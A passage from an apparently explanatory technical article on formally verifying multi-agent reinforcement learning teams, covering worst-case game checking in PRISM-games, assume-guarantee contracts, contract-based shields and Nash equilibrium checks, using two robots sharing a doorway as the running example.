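| A waits | 1 | 0 |

If both wait, B can enter at the last step, and A then either crashes or runs out of time. A's best choice is to enter with probability ½, which guarantees success with probability ½ whatever B does. With three steps left, the 0 in the bottom right becomes ½, and the guaranteed probability rises to ⅔. With k steps left it is (k − 1)/k, or 0.95 for k = 20. Without a deadline, A can guarantee any probability below 1, but not 1 itself.

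The operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ concerns A's best possible strategy, which may not be the one it learned. To check the trained A, an engineer fixes A's network, leaves B's choices open and computes the lowest probability of success over all of B's possible strategies. In this example, that probability is 0 for any deterministic A, because B can enter at the same step as A if that step is predictable, or wait forever if A waits for B.

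The robots also have to choose at the same time. If B saw A's move first, B could always crash into A or keep waiting, so A could guarantee nothing, whereas A would always succeed if it saw B's move first. Early versions of PRISM-games handled only games in which agents take turns. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues added simultaneous moves in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020).

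Their 2022 overview includes a similar problem, in which three users send data packets over a shared channel and packets sent together are more likely to fail. When one user has to meet a deadline against two hostile users, its best strategy is also to choose at random when to send, until the others have sent their packets or the deadline is close.

### Partners that keep their promises

A worst-case check rejects many teams that would work well, because most partners are not hostile. An assume-guarantee contract narrows the range of partner behaviour that each robot must handle. Each robot must satisfy a formula about its own behaviour, called its guarantee, and may assume that the other robot satisfies its guarantee too.

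For the doorway, the natural promise is "enter only when the other robot is outside". This isn't enough, because both robots are outside at the start and could enter together. They need a rule for breaking ties, such as letting A enter only on odd-numbered steps and B only on even-numbered ones. Suppose that crossing takes two steps again, one to enter the doorway and one to leave it. The engineer then proceeds as follows:

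1. Write the promises. A enters only on odd-numbered steps, and only if B was outside the doorway one step earlier. B enters only on even-numbered steps, and only if A was outside one step earlier.
2. Check that the two promises together rule out a crash. A crash requires either that one robot enters while the other is inside, which breaks a promise, or that both enter at once, which the odd and even steps prevent. This check doesn't involve the networks.
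3. Check A's network against every possible B that keeps its promise. B's own network is not part of this model.
4. Check B's network against every possible A that keeps its promise.

If someone later replaces B, only the last check needs repeating. The pairwise models in the drone study also left out most of the team, but they relied on estimates of how the omitted drones behave. The promise here covers everything B might do.

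The argument looks circular. A's network may never have encountered a B that enters out of turn, and A might respond by doing the same. The checks therefore show only that each robot waits its turn if the other does, which would also be true if neither robot waited.

Induction over time removes the circularity. The check on A shows that if B has kept its promise up to step t, A keeps its own at step t + 1. The check on B shows the same with the roles swapped. Both robots start outside the doorway, so neither has broken its promise at step 0. If both have kept their promises up to step t, the two checks together show that both keep them at step t + 1, so both keep them at every step.

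The same inductive argument fails for reaching, because there is no step at which a guarantee to do something "eventually" is first broken. Suppose robot A is guaranteed to cross eventually if robot B does, and B is guaranteed to cross eventually if A does. Both guarantees hold if the robots wait forever, since neither condition is ever met.

A deadline solves this problem. Robot A could guarantee that it will finish crossing by step 10, and robot B could guarantee that it will stay out until then and finish crossing by step 20. A missed deadline occurs at a definite step, so the induction works again.

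### Shields built from contracts

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses contracts to build shields, which are programs that remove unsafe actions from an agent's options before the agent chooses.

Their introductory example has the same structure as the doorway. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. If each agent's shield has to be safe whatever the other agent does, neither agent may ever choose 1. Under the same requirement, the doorway robots would both wait forever. But if agent 2 is guaranteed to always choose 0, agent 1's shield can allow both options.

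To test a contract, the program first checks that the promises together imply the team's safety requirement. It then combines a finite model of the environment with an automaton for each promise and removes every state where an agent has broken a promise. In each remaining state, it looks for a set of allowed actions for each agent such that every combination of those actions leads to a remaining state. It deletes any state with no such sets and repeats until nothing changes. If the starting state remains, the contract passes, and each agent's shield permits only that agent's allowed actions. Adalat and colleagues prove by induction over time that no run of the shielded team violates the requirement.

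This guarantee still holds after retraining, because it covers every policy an agent could follow while using its shield. It doesn't cover a replacement robot without a shield, or robots that use shields from different contracts, which could again both go first and crash. The agents therefore have to agree on which contract is active, and the safety theorem allows them to switch contracts only between episodes. Each agent also has to be able to work out its allowed actions from what it observes.

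The method is limited for reach-avoid properties because it treats every outcome with a nonzero probability as possible. On the slippery floor, where any entry might end in a crash, the only safe contract would keep both robots out of the doorway permanently. Adalat and colleagues leave probabilistic promises to future work.

The promises are also limited to safety properties. Their language replaces until with "weak until", written W, which doesn't require the second condition ever to become true. The formula ¬*crash* W *done* therefore holds for two robots that never move. A contract can prove that a team avoids crashes, but not that it reaches its goal, which still has to be measured.

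The experiments cover six simulated tasks, with three training runs for each method.

| Task | Safety requirement | Contracts tried | Contracts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | keep a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 |
| Grid routing | keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 |
| Trains on a single track | no deadlock | 4,097 | 337 |
| Foraging | no failed attempts to load food | 4,097 | 390 |
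| Warehouse | make way for robots with requested shelves | 1,369 | 16 |
| Pressure plates | the runner can always get back | 2 | 1 |

In the pressure-plate task, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, goes through to a goal. Until it reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back. A shield that must work whatever the other two do has to keep the runner from going through the doors, because a door might close behind it. In the contract that passed, each holder guarantees that it will not leave its plate before the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through.

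In the pressure-plate, grid-routing and warehouse tasks, no set of independent shields could enforce the requirement. In the other three tasks, independent shields existed, but the contract teams earned more reward than teams using those shields, and almost as much as a centrally controlled team. The rewards were measured, while the absence of safety violations is proved, provided that the finite model includes everything that can happen.

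### Contracts for mixed teams

Klukas and Neary's contracts do cover reaching. Each contract specifies a subtask, the automaton that tracks it, a time limit, a required probability of success and a rule for choosing the next subtask. An agent meets the contract only if it achieves the required probability from every state in which the subtask can begin. Klukas and Neary prove that if each agent meets its contract, the team meets the combined contract. An engineer can therefore replace a knight with a rook that meets the same contract and leave the other agents unchanged, as long as the new assignment is legal.

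This approach avoids circular waiting because only one subtask is active at a time. The proof assumes that idle agents don't interfere with the active one. This assumption holds in the chess-piece maze, where several pieces can share a cell. In the doorway example, B could block A by standing idle in the doorway, so B's contract would also have to require B to finish outside it.

Klukas and Neary estimated the probabilities in the experiments by testing each agent on each subtask in 128 episodes from sampled starting states, and they say that the results are not certified lower bounds for the worst case. In the maze, where moves went wrong 20% of the time, the king initially pressed the first yellow plate in only 1% of tests and reached the throne in 55%. The program then changed the route and reassigned subtasks. By the end of training, the estimates for the six subtasks in the final plan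 were all at least 98%, and their product was about 96%. The evidence that the whole team could complete the maze is one recorded run.

On three other benchmarks, the teams from all five training runs succeeded in all 50 of their final tests. For each team, this shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most about 5.8%. In short timing tests, the baselines took about 7 to 11 times as long to train as the contract method. But they used neural networks while the contract method used simple lookup tables, so the difference may have little to do with contracts.

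### Agents with their own goals

Some partners have their own goals, so they are neither hostile nor sure to keep a promise. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can increase its payoff by changing only its own policy. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) requires the policy to be an equilibrium in every state, so that no agent has a reason to switch partway through. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) extends the method from two coalitions to several.

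In PRISM-games, an equilibrium requirement for the doorway could be

⟨⟨A : B⟩⟩(NE, SW)max≥1.5(P[¬*crash* U *goal A*] + P[¬*crash* U *goal B*]).

NE stands for Nash equilibrium and SW for "social welfare", which selects an equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The formula is true if that total is at least 1.5. It bounds only the sum, so one robot could always succeed while the other succeeds half the time. It also describes only the best equilibrium, which the trained team may not follow.

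The 2022 overview by Kwiatkowska and colleagues gives an example of three cars at an intersection, where the second car's path crosses the paths of the other two. In the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, the second car yields and the others proceed, with payoffs of 5, −5 and 5. A shared random signal, like a traffic light, can make this fairer by letting the second car go half the time and the other two go the other half, so each car's average payoff is 0.

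The overview then makes the second driver reckless by reducing their penalty for a pile-up from 1,000 to 4.5. The penalty for yielding is 5, so the driver now prefers to proceed, and the original arrangement is no longer an equilibrium. The result of an equilibrium check therefore depends on the assumptions about what the other agents want.

Even with the right payoffs, an equilibrium doesn't protect the other agents when one agent deviates. Suppose both doorway robots care only about being safely across after one step. If A goes and B waits, A succeeds with probability 1 and B with probability 0. This is an equilibrium because B would still get 0 if it entered too. But if B did enter, the robots would crash and A's probability of success would fall from 1 to 0.

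In their paper on rational strategies, Adalat and colleagues give each agent its own temporal goal and probability threshold. In one game, a guard must touch an intruder with probability at least 0.3, while the intruder must avoid contact with probability at least 0.5. An agent's payoff is its probability of achieving its goal. The method looks for an equilibrium in which one chosen agent meets its threshold, even if the others miss theirs.

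Adalat and colleagues can use sampled runs to certify that a trained team meets its thresholds, but they have no comparable certificate for equilibrium. They test for equilibrium by freezing all the agents except one and training that agent further to see whether it can improve. They prove that one learning algorithm, Nash-Q, converges to an equilibrium under certain conditions, but it finished only on the simplest of the eight games, a repeated stag hunt, and timed out after 96 hours on the others.

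They also point out that a joint policy that meets every threshold need not be an equilibrium. Suppose robot B needs to cross safely with probability at least 0.8, and under its policy it stops for good on 10% of runs and crosses safely on the rest. B meets its threshold but would gain by always crossing. An equilibrium can also miss a threshold. When both robots want to be across after one step, letting A go first is an equilibrium in which B never succeeds.

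For the teams the paper reports in detail, every agent met its threshold in all five training runs in only two of the eight games, the stag hunt and a coin-collecting game. In the apple-collecting game described earlier, the other three agents achieved their goals in 60.8%, 0.1% and 0.5% of runs. Training individual agents further produced improvements totaling 0.206, well above the paper's tolerance of 0.05.

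In the game with the guard, no amount of training could have produced an equilibrium that meets the guard's required success probability of 0.3. The intruder has a strategy that limits the guard's success probability to about 0.13, so if the guard succeeded with probability above 0.18, the intruder could gain more than the equilibrium's tolerance by switching to that strategy.

The same number shows that the trained pair wasn't an equilibrium either. The guard never touched the intruder in the final tests, and a search for improvements through further training found none. But a guard with the best response can achieve at least 0.13 against any intruder, so a better policy existed. Adalat and colleagues warn that low scores in this search don't establish stability. They calculate that with 32 test episodes, the margin of error for two agents is about 0.52, ten times the tolerance.
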